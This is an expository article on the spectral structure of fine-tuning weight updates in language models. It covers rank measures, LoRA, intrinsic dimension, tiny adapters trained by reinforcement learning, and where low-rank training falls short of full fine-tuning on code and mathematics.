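# Spectral signatures of new structure in fine-tuned weight updates

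## What a weight update is and how its structure is measured

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is a much smaller round of further training that adapts the model to something narrower, such as following instructions or writing programs. The model stores what it learns in both stages in its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. The weight update, written ΔW, is a fine-tuned matrix minus its pretrained counterpart, which gives the net change that fine-tuning made to that matrix.

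Researchers study ΔW because they often cannot tell from behaviour alone how fine-tuning changed the model. A model that solves problems it failed before fine-tuning may have acquired a new mechanism, or it may already have had the mechanism and now apply it more readily. Without running the model, researchers can use linear algebra to measure how large ΔW is, how many independent directions it uses, and how those directions lie relative to the ones in the pretrained matrix. They disagree about how much these measurements reveal about mechanisms.

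Fine-tuning comes in several forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers to prompts. Continued pretraining trains it to predict the next token, as in the original pretraining, but on new text, usually a large unlabelled collection from one domain. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known final number, supplies the reward. The amount of data varies widely. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) used roughly 100,000 prompt-and-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning and up to 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining, both on the language model Llama-2-7B.

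### Weight matrices and their singular directions

A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns turns n input numbers into m output numbers. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly input j affects output i. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these matrices are mainly in the attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately. A single attention matrix in Llama-2-7B is 4096 by 4096, with almost 17 million entries.

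Single entries are a poor unit of description, because information inside a network usually takes the form of patterns spread over many coordinates. The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies a better one. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each σ is a singular value, a strength that is never negative. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, multiplied by σ₁. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the singular values are listed from largest to smallest, and this list is the matrix's spectrum. For example, diag(4, 2, 1) is the matrix with 4, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It sends input 1 to output 1 with strength 4, input 2 to output 2 with strength 2, and input 3 to output 3 with strength 1, so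 its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. In a real weight matrix, each singular vector mixes thousands of coordinates.

The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix. The singular values also determine how closely a matrix of lower rank can approximate the original. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) restates in its supplement a classical theorem that keeping the k largest pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank k, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squared singular values left out. Researchers therefore weigh a direction by its squared singular value, which they call its energy. In diag(4, 2, 1), the total energy is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21, and the top direction holds 76% of it.

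In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare singular vectors before and after fine-tuning by taking the absolute value of the cosine between them. They ignore the sign because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves their contribution to the matrix unchanged, so a cosine of −1 means the same as a cosine of 1. An absolute value near 1 means that fine-tuning has kept the direction, while a value near 0 means that it has turned it nearly perpendicular to the old one.

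### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight may change, and ΔW can have any rank up to the smaller of m and n. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, restricts the update in advance. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns. The adapted matrix is

W + (α/r)BA

where the user sets both r and the scaling constant α. Dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero at first and the model begins exactly where pretraining left it. An input passes through A, which squeezes it into r numbers, and then through B, which expands those r numbers into m outputs. Nothing that the training data contain can push the rank of the product above r.

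A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, LoRA trains 4096 × 16 numbers in B and 16 × 4096 in A, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. After training, the user can add the product BA to W and run the model with its original architecture. Full fine-tuning and LoRA therefore both produce a ΔW of the same shape, so their updates can be compared directly. LoRA does not always match the performance of full fine-tuning, and it can fall well short on code and mathematics.

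Hu and colleagues motivated LoRA with the hypothesis that the weight change needed for adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". The rank of a finished LoRA adapter is not evidence for this hypothesis, because it is low only because the user set r to a low number. Informative evidence comes from how well a low-rank adapter performs and from the spectrum of an unrestricted update.

### Four measures of rank

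An update from full fine-tuning almost always has full rank, because training changes every direction at least slightly. Counting nonzero singular values is therefore useless, so researchers use measures that account for the size of each singular value. Suppose a LoRA adapter with r = 8 produces an update with one singular value of 10 and seven of 3. The squares sum to 100 + 7 × 9 = 163.

| Measure | Definition | Value for this list |
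|---|---|---|
| Nominal rank | the r that the user set | 8 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest leading directions that hold 90% of the summed σ² | 7 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 2.51 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | 1.63 |

For the 90% energy rank, the target is 0.9 × 163 = 146.7. The top direction contributes 100 and each weaker one contributes 9, so reaching the target takes the top direction and six weaker ones, which gives a rank of seven. The participation ratio is 163² / (10,000 + 7 × 81) = 26,569 / 10,567, or about 2.5. The stable rank is 163 / 100 = 1.63. The measures differ because the update has one strong direction and a long, flat tail of weaker ones. The energy rank includes most of the tail, while the stable rank depends mostly on the top direction.

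Altaf (2026) relates these quantities in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. Let pᵢ be the share of the energy in direction i. The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ² and the stable rank is 1/p₁. Both belong to the Rényi family of entropy-based ranks, in which a single parameter controls how much the strongest directions dominate. The family runs from a plain count of nonzero directions to the stable rank. Some studies instead use the entropy effective rank, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the singular values, normalized to sum to 1. For the list above it is about 7.0, so it behaves much like the 90% energy rank.

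Nominal rank exists only for adapters and sets an upper limit on the rank of the resulting update. The stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends it for numerical work because it changes continuously with the matrix, whereas the ordinary rank jumps as soon as a zero singular value becomes slightly positive. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the participation ratio both to weight matrices and to hidden activations, the intermediate values that a network computes from data. A low value for activations describes the data as the network represents them, and is easily confused with a low value for ΔW, which describes the weight update.

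Like the list of eight, real updates have a few large values and many small ones. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on 10,000 instruction examples and averaged the measures over 168 matrices, each as a fraction of the highest possible rank. The 90% energy rank was 0.54, the participation ratio 0.38 and the stable rank 0.097. For noise, measured as the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, the figures were 0.72, 0.75 and 0.44. The update's 90% energy rank is therefore about a quarter below the noise value, while its stable rank is 78% below. Someone who knew only that 54% of the directions are needed for 90% of the energy would probably call the update diffuse.

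An m by n matrix of independent Gaussian noise has a stable rank close to mn/(√m + √n)². For a square matrix this is a quarter of the maximum, or about 1024 when the matrix is 4096 by 4096. A stable rank of 100 in a matrix that size is therefore very low, about a tenth of the noise value.

Subtracting the weights can also give a misleading update. Many models store weights in bf16, a number format with only 8 significant bits, so a change smaller than half the rounding step is lost. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed, and the measured update was largely an artefact of rounding. Another possible error is to subtract the wrong base model. This can happen with OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers also publish intermediate versions. The weights of its main released base model and its released supervised fine-tune had a cosine of 0.00,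 so the fine-tune could not have started from that base model. Their difference still had a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, close to the 0.080 of the true update, which Altaf computed from a base checkpoint on another branch. On this evidence, a low stable rank does not establish that one model was fine-tuned from the other.

### Construction and reuse

Here, construction means fine-tuning that builds a computation the pretrained model lacks, and reuse means fine-tuning that re-weights or redirects computations already there. For example, when a model learns to add long numbers, the training is reuse if the pretrained layers can already carry digits correctly but seldom do so for the relevant prompts, and fine-tuning strengthens what triggers them to. It is construction if no part of the pretrained model carries digits and fine-tuning creates a part that does.

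An update's rank does not determine whether it reuses existing routes or constructs new ones, even if low rank is taken to mean a small, targeted change and high rank a broad one. A very small change can open a route that did not exist, and a very broad one can consist of slight adjustments to thousands of existing routes. Hu and colleagues came close to linking high rank with construction in a thought experiment. They did not expect a small rank r to work for every task, and suggested that retraining the whole model could well do better when the task is in a different language from the pretraining text. The example is plausible, but it concerns how much the model has to learn rather than whether it needs new routes.

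The rank measures describe only ΔW's own spectrum. How the singular vectors of W + ΔW differ from those of W is a separate question, and a three-by-three example shows how different the two answers can be.

Let W = diag(4, 2, 1), and consider two possible updates, A and B (unrelated to LoRA's two factors). Update A adds 6 to the first diagonal entry, which raises the strength of the existing path from input 1 to output 1 from 4 to 10. Update B adds 6 in row 1, column 2. Input 2, which used to reach only output 2, now also reaches output 1, with strength 6 compared with input 1's 4.

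Each update is a matrix with a single nonzero entry of 6, so both have singular values (6, 0, 0). The 90% energy rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank all equal 1 for both updates, and any other measure computed only from the singular values of ΔW also has the same value for both.

The singular vectors of the finished matrices do differ. After update A they are still the coordinate axes, and only the largest singular value has changed. After update B the rows of the matrix are (4, 6, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and its singular values are about 7.41, 1.08 and 1. The top left singular vector, the output direction, is (0.97, 0.23, 0), which has cosine 0.97 with the old one. The top right singular vector, the input direction, is (0.53, 0.85, 0), which has cosine 0.85 with input 2 and only 0.53 with the old top input. Checking only the output direction would therefore miss most of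 the change. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) describes "intruder dimensions", which are leading singular vectors unlike any pretrained one. Neither vector here qualifies, because both still lie close to an old axis.

The two updates also differ in how strongly W already connected the directions that ΔW connects. The strength is 4 for update A and 0 for update B. Hu and colleagues measured it for a rank-4 adapter on one attention matrix in layer 48 of GPT-3. Restricted to the adapter's input and output directions, the pretrained matrix had size 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions, while the update had size 6.91. They concluded that LoRA amplifies features that the model had learned in pretraining but did not emphasise, here by a factor of about 21. The overlap is clearly above chance, but 0.32 is small next to the full matrix's size of 61.95.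 An update that amplifies such a weak connection more than twentyfold lies somewhere between update A and update B.

Whether update B counts as reuse depends on how strictly we define reuse. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) tests singular value fine-tuning, which changes only the strengths and holds every pretrained singular vector fixed, so it can produce update A but not update B. Yu and colleagues' method also keeps the pretrained vectors, but it trains a full block of coefficients that can link any of the leading k input directions to any of the leading k output directions. This block can express update B once k is at least 2. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the method performed about as well as other parameter-efficient methods while training 0.2% of the parameters. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that adaptation can work by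 re-weighting what the model learned in pretraining. The result supports reuse in the looser sense, which includes rerouting. But the claim is informative only when k is small, because at its maximum k the block could express every possible update.

In trained networks, too, the rank of an update and its effect on the pretrained singular directions have to be measured separately. Turkoglu and colleagues fully fine-tuned DINOv2 and DINOv3, two generations of an image model, to map crops from series of satellite pictures. The update to DINOv2 had an entropy effective rank of 0.57 of the maximum, and the 32 leading singular directions before and after training had an overlap of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. For DINOv3, both the effective rank and the overlap were higher, at 0.76 and 0.91. The two models differ in architecture and pretraining recipe, so the comparison does not isolate a cause,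 but it shows that an update can have a high rank without replacing the leading pretrained directions.

Preserved directions also need careful interpretation. Yu and colleagues found that leading singular vectors are preserved mainly because ΔW is small relative to W. In some cases, however, the update was about as large as the pretrained matrix, and the vectors were preserved because the update was aligned with them, as update A is. Turkoglu and colleagues add that high overlap can also mean the model has hardly adapted, so they interpret it alongside task performance.

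A weight update can also cause forgetting, a loss of performance on the pretraining distribution or on tasks outside the fine-tuning domain, which this algebra does not measure. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting after training on code or mathematics, using the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Shuttleworth and colleagues used a smaller model and measured the rise in its prediction loss on a sample of the original pretraining text. Forgetting can happen without construction. Update A adds no new path, yet it makes the signal at output 1 two and a half times as strong for every old input that has a component along input 1, including inputs unrelated to the new task.

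## How few trained parameters are enough: intrinsic dimension

Rank describes a weight update after training. Researchers can also limit training to a small number of trainable values beforehand and measure how well the model still learns. If a few hundred values are enough to adapt a model with hundreds of millions of weights, the pretrained weights would seem to contain most of what the task needs, though this inference depends on what the researchers count.

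### Training inside a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the experiment. Put all D weights of a network into one long list, θ. Ordinary training adjusts every entry of the list. The restricted version writes

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights, P is a matrix of random numbers with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. θ₀ and P stay frozen. Training starts at z = 0, so the network begins exactly at θ₀, and gradient descent then adjusts only z. Each entry of z moves all D weights at once along one fixed random direction. The experimenter repeats the run with larger values of d until the network performs well enough. The smallest d that works is the intrinsic dimension.

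A toy problem from the same work shows why a small d can succeed. Take 1,000 numbers and require the first hundred to sum to 1, the second hundred to sum to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution and still have a solution. A random flat subspace of dimension 10 will almost surely meet the 990-dimensional set of solutions, because 10 + 990 = 1,000, while one of dimension 9 will almost surely miss it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of conditions that training has to satisfy.

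The solutions of a real network do not form a flat set. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define the intrinsic dimension of a set of any shape as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set with probability one. They prove that for any bounded set, however large, this dimension equals the full number of parameters, because a smaller random plane always has some chance of missing the set. Practical measurements therefore need a tolerance, and they also need an optimiser that can find a solution when the plane contains one.

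Li and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They had tried requiring an exact match, but the measured intrinsic dimension varied too much. It could approach D when the baseline was very well tuned, or drop sharply when the restriction happened to improve generalisation slightly.

With the 90% rule, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 trained numbers to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A convolutional network, whose design suits images, needed 290. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Balancing a simulated pendulum took four trained numbers, while problems harder than MNIST took more. A fully connected network needed 9,000 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and ImageNet, a much larger image collection,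 required over 500,000.

Li and colleagues treat the intrinsic dimension as an upper limit on a solution's description length, the amount of information needed to write it down. The limit can be very loose. When they gave 50,000 digit images random labels, so that the network could only memorise them, the intrinsic dimension rose to 190,000. Storing 190,000 parameters at 32 bits each takes about 6 million bits, whereas storing the 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits.

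### Starting from a pretrained model

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) repeats the experiment with pretrained weights as θ₀. Its main models and tasks are small by current standards. The models, BERT and RoBERTa, have at most a few hundred million weights, and the tasks have yes-or-no answers. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions, with about 363,000 training examples.

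They also tried a variant that lets training control how much each layer moves. For layer i it uses

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

and trains the scaling factors λᵢ together with z. The factors count towards the total, so a model with m layers has d − m numbers left for z. RoBERTa-Large reached the 90% mark on MRPC with 207 trained numbers in this variant and 322 without layer scaling. BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 1,861. On QQP, RoBERTa-Large needed 774 either way. These totals cover the output classifier as well, which started from random weights.

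The 90% rule makes these results look stronger than they are. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, a restricted run passes at 76.5%. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores 50%, so a run that just passes has made only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's gain over guessing.

Tracking one model through pretraining gives better evidence that pretraining matters. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. They compared each checkpoint with full fine-tuning of that same checkpoint. Later checkpoints generally performed better, so they met a higher standard with fewer trained parameters. Easy tasks had lower intrinsic dimensions than hard ones throughout.

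They also found lower intrinsic dimensions in larger models. This evidence is weaker because training a series of models that differed only in size was too expensive, so they compared published models that also differed in pretraining method. Size is not the only factor, since RoBERTa models did better than others of similar size.

Aghajanyan and colleagues used the intrinsic dimension, d, to derive a limit on overfitting. With m training examples, the error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by at most a term of order √(d/m). For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. Using all 355 million weights as d gives about 310, which places no useful limit on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The formula leaves out constants, so 0.24 is not itself a guarantee. The limit also applies only to models trained inside the d-dimensional subspace, and they left open whether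 ordinary fine-tuning stays in any such subspace.

### Few parameters and low rank

Hu and colleagues cited both of these works as the inspiration for their low-rank hypothesis, but it does not follow from the earlier results.

To see why, take the rows of P that belong to one weight matrix and fold each column back into the shape of that matrix. This gives d random matrices P₁, …, P_d, and the update is

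ΔW = z₁P₁ + z₂P₂ + … + z_dP_d

If the entries of P are Gaussian, each of these matrices has full rank with probability one, and their weighted sum generally does too. Even with d = 1, training the single number z₁ gives a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix an update of rank 1,024, with a stable rank of about 256, the value for pure noise. With 200 trained numbers, the spectrum still looks much like noise. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured projection to save memory, but it approximates a dense Gaussian one, so their 207 trained numbers determine an update that is spread over every direction.

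A low-rank update can still require many trained parameters. Hu and colleagues trained about 4.7 million when they adapted the query and value matrices in all 96 layers of GPT-3 at rank 1.

Still, a low intrinsic dimension suggests that the set of good solutions is very large, and such a large set may well include some low-rank updates. Even rank-1 adapters have far more than 207 free parameters, which would be enough to reach a solution if only the number of parameters mattered. But low-rank matrices do not form a randomly oriented flat subspace, so having enough parameters does not guarantee that they can reach one.

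Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis by varying r. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, adapting the query and value matrices gave 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 91.3% and 91.4%. When they adapted only the query matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was lower at rank 1 (68.8%) than at rank 4 (70.5%). They also compared the input directions of separately trained rank-8 and rank-64 adapters and found substantial overlap only in the strongest direction. These tests show that low-rank updates were sufficient for the two tasks, but they do not measure the rank of the update that full fine-tuning makes.

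Later work sometimes drops the distinction. *MAP* (2025), which proposes a modified form of LoRA, calls the low intrinsic rank of weight updates an "observation" and credits it to the two intrinsic-dimension studies, but neither study measured the rank of an update.

### Reasoning with thirteen trained parameters

The most extreme recent results come from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a method called TinyLoRA because ordinary LoRA cannot be made small enough: even at rank 1 it trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TinyLoRA computes the SVD of each pretrained matrix, keeps the leading r directions, and sets

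ΔW = UΣ(c₁P₁ + … + c_kP_k)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the r pieces that it keeps. The P matrices are random, frozen and only r by r, so training changes only the coefficients c. Groups of weight matrices can share the same coefficients, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter. The main experiments used r = 2. Unlike an update from a random subspace, the resulting update has both few trained parameters and a rank of at most 2, and it can only recombine the two strongest pretrained directions of each matrix.

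On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% after reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. With 120 it reached 95%. Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics questions:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
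| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K here, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Morris and colleagues took the figures for no training and full training from an earlier study with its own evaluation set-up. Training 13 parameters adds 15 points or fewer than 4, depending on the baseline. The 12-point gap between scores for the same untrained model suggests that prompting or answer format accounts for part of the larger gain.

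The table also shows that the number of trained parameters needed depends heavily on the threshold. Under the older rule of 90% of full performance, the untrained model already passes on GSM8K, so the task would need no trained parameters. On the six-test average, 13 would be enough. A stricter test measures the share of full training's improvement that is recovered. By this measure, 13 parameters recover about 66% and 196 recover 87%.

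Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones, the same trend Aghajanyan and colleagues saw. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case some of the gain could come from recalling them. They tested the models only on mathematics.

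### How the training signal changes the number

Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K answers did much worse than reinforcement learning in the same tiny adapters. It reached 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is based on how much information each kind of training provides. An example answer contains the reasoning that matters along with incidental choices of wording, and supervised training pushes the model to reproduce all of it. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempted answer. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, the rewards contain at most 90,000 bits. This is still far more than the 208 bits that 13 numbers can store, but all of it concerns success rather than wording.

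However, the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the answers. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, while the supervised runs used answers from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide evidence that a tiny adapter can store what a model learns from detailed feedback, at least when the feedback applies to the model's own answers and a larger adapter has already been used for exploration. They first trained a larger adapter by reinforcement learning and used the result as a teacher. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then generated its own answers, and the teacher supplied a training signal at every token. On mathematics, the student earned about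 10% more reward on average than a TinyLoRA adapter trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

The students were small enough for Zhu and colleagues to compute the kind of guarantees that Aghajanyan and colleagues had only sketched. In all four domains they tried, the lower limit on accuracy for new problems was above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's.

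The training signal also matters when the update is unrestricted. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after full-parameter reinforcement learning, the rank-1 part of the update carries almost all of the gain in reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed a higher rank. This is more direct evidence of a low-rank change than TinyLoRA, though the rank-1 part of an update to a large matrix still consists of thousands of numbers.

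The size of the smallest adapter that works also depends partly on how easy the adapter is to train. In TinyLoRA, keeping more than two pretrained directions made performance worse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that LoRA's performance in RLVR was stable at low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ranks, even though a high-rank adapter can express every update that a low-rank one can. A small adapter can presumably also fail for reasons unrelated to capacity, so its failure does not prove that the task needs more information than the adapter can hold.

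### What a short description implies about reuse

The 208 trained bits cannot hold the rules of arithmetic or a method for reading word problems, and the random matrices in TinyLoRA carry no information about the task. Nearly everything in a correct solution must therefore be reused from the pretrained weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that training changes only its style, for example by making its answers longer.

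A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a network's activations. It changes no weight matrix, so ΔW is zero everywhere. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors in a frozen image generator, which improved more than either of two versions with trainable weights. The paper also fitted steering vectors to imitate models that had already been fine-tuned. A LoRA adapter of the same size recovered detectably more of the gain than the vectors did when the imitated model had been trained by supervised fine-tuning, but not when it had been trained by reinforcement learning.

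Yet low intrinsic dimensions also occur where there are no pretrained mechanisms to reuse. Li and colleagues started their digit classifiers from random weights, and training 750 numbers was enough for a network to learn to recognise digits. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that learn to solve a differential equation. From a random start, training in only 10 random directions reached the same loss as training the whole network, although it took longer. These problems may be easy, but they show that a low intrinsic dimension alone is not evidence of reuse. The fall in intrinsic dimension during pretraining is better evidence, because the tasks and the architecture stay the same while the starting weights improve. Even so, pretraining could lower the dimension by supplying useful parts rather than a complete mechanism.

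Changing a few numbers can also be enough to make existing parts compute something new. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output max(0, x₁ + x₂ − b) always outputs 0 when b = 2. Changing b to 1, while leaving both connections as they were, makes the unit compute a logical AND, with output 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A steering vector can make this kind of change. Update B in the three-by-three example went further and used one number to create a connection that the old matrix lacked.

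The size of the description therefore limits how much information training added, but it does not show whether the pretrained model had ever run the finished computation. On GSM8K, the pretrained model's behaviour answers much of that question, since it already solves up to 88% of the problems. The answer is less clear on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Training 13 parameters raised the score from about one correct answer to about five. This may have triggered procedures the model already had in full, or connected parts that had never worked together.

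## Where low-rank training learns less: code, mathematics and memorisation

Tiny adapters did well on problems that the model could often solve already. Much larger adapters can still fall short of full fine-tuning when the training data contain a lot that is new to the model, such as billions of tokens of program code. This might happen because low-rank updates can only reuse pretrained computations, while full fine-tuning can also build new ones. But too few parameters, poor optimisation or a large volume of new facts could also cause the shortfall, so we can't tell from the shortfall alone when fine-tuning starts to build new computations.

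### The comparison on Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, in both pretraining and instruction tuning on code and mathematics. Code pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python. Mathematics pretraining used 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, partly repeated to reach 20 billion. The instruction sets were far smaller, with 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers and 103 million tokens of mathematics problems. The researchers applied adapters to every attention and MLP matrix and searched over learning rates for both methods.

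The code benchmark is HumanEval, 164 tasks in which the model writes a Python function that must pass unit tests. The mathematics benchmark is GSM8K. The table gives the fraction of problems solved.

| Setting | LoRA, r = 16 | LoRA, r = 64 | LoRA, r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics pretraining | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.293 |
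| Code instruction tuning | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics instruction tuning | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.634 | 0.642 |

These are the best scores during training, except for the LoRA scores for code instruction tuning, which come from the fourth pass through the data.

In pretraining, no rank matched full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. On code, rank 256 needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the score that full fine-tuning had after 4 billion (0.218). On mathematics, it never reached the score that full fine-tuning had after 4 billion tokens. It improved on the base model's GSM8K score of 0.145 by only about 40% as much as full fine-tuning did. Rank 256 fell short even though its adapter trains about 640 million parameters on this model, almost a tenth as many as full fine-tuning.

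With instruction tuning, by contrast, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code, and rank 64 came close on mathematics. But when the models sampled their answers more randomly, full fine-tuning solved more code problems than rank 256 unless each model had at least 64 attempts per problem.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that lower ranks were enough for mathematics instruction tuning because English word problems are closer to the pretraining data than code is. On this view, a larger domain shift needs a higher rank. This is plausible for the lower half of the table but does not fit the upper half well. The mathematical web pages were overwhelmingly in English, yet LoRA fell further behind on them than on Python. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the sizes of the gaps are only roughly comparable, and the study did not measure domain shift directly.

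The gap also disappeared on a broader dataset. Biderman and colleagues trained the same model on Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science and code. LoRA's best GSM8K score was 0.335, at rank 256, compared with 0.324 for full fine-tuning. Even at rank 16, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a test of chat quality, although that test has only 80 questions.

### Learning and forgetting together

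On code, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA but also forgot more. Early in pretraining, the LoRA models averaged about 0.645 on the three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the average was 0.635 for rank 16, 0.617 for rank 256 and 0.545 for full fine-tuning. After pretraining on mathematics, rank 256 and full fine-tuning were almost the same, with lowest scores of 0.616 and 0.613 respectively.

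Code instruction tuning gives the best evidence that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns as much. LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.498 on HumanEval after four passes through the training data, and 0.631 on the older skills. Full fine-tuning needed eight passes to reach 0.497 on HumanEval, and by then its score on the older skills had dropped to 0.446. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, did not reproduce LoRA's advantage.

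On mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. In pretraining, it reached much higher GSM8K scores than LoRA without forgetting more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also cites Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that LoRA does not always forget less.

### When LoRA keeps up

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under most conditions typical of post-training. The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, ranks from 1 to 512, and one dataset each for instruction following and reasoning. The team searched for the best learning rate for every condition and measured the loss on tokens instead of scoring finished answers.

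High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning produced nearly the same loss curve. Lower ranks followed that curve at first, then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with harder problems, LoRA and full fine-tuning both produced longer reasoning in which the model backtracked and checked its own work.

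To match full fine-tuning in practice, the adapters had to cover all layers, especially the MLP layers, and use a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers alone, though both trained about a quarter of a billion parameters. A fit across 14 models put the ratio of learning rates at 9.8.

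Thinking Machines Lab attributes the point where low ranks fall behind to limited capacity. It assumes that a network can store about 2 bits per trained parameter and that a typical dataset contains about 1 bit per token. The second figure is an upper limit because it measures what a model needs to memorise the data perfectly, and learning that carries over to new text should need less. If each attempted answer supplies one bit, reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits, which even a rank-1 adapter can hold.

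When the data exceed this capacity, the loss keeps falling, but by less per step. Large batches, meaning many examples per step, also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. The likely cause is that a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix.

At the estimated capacity of 2 bits per parameter, Biderman and colleagues' rank-256 adapter could hold about 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens contain up to 20 billion bits. We would therefore expect the adapter to learn less than full fine-tuning in pretraining. The timing of the shortfall fits the estimate for mathematics, where rank 256 was level with full fine-tuning at 2 billion tokens and behind it at 4 billion. It fits less well for code, where full fine-tuning was already ahead at 1 billion tokens.

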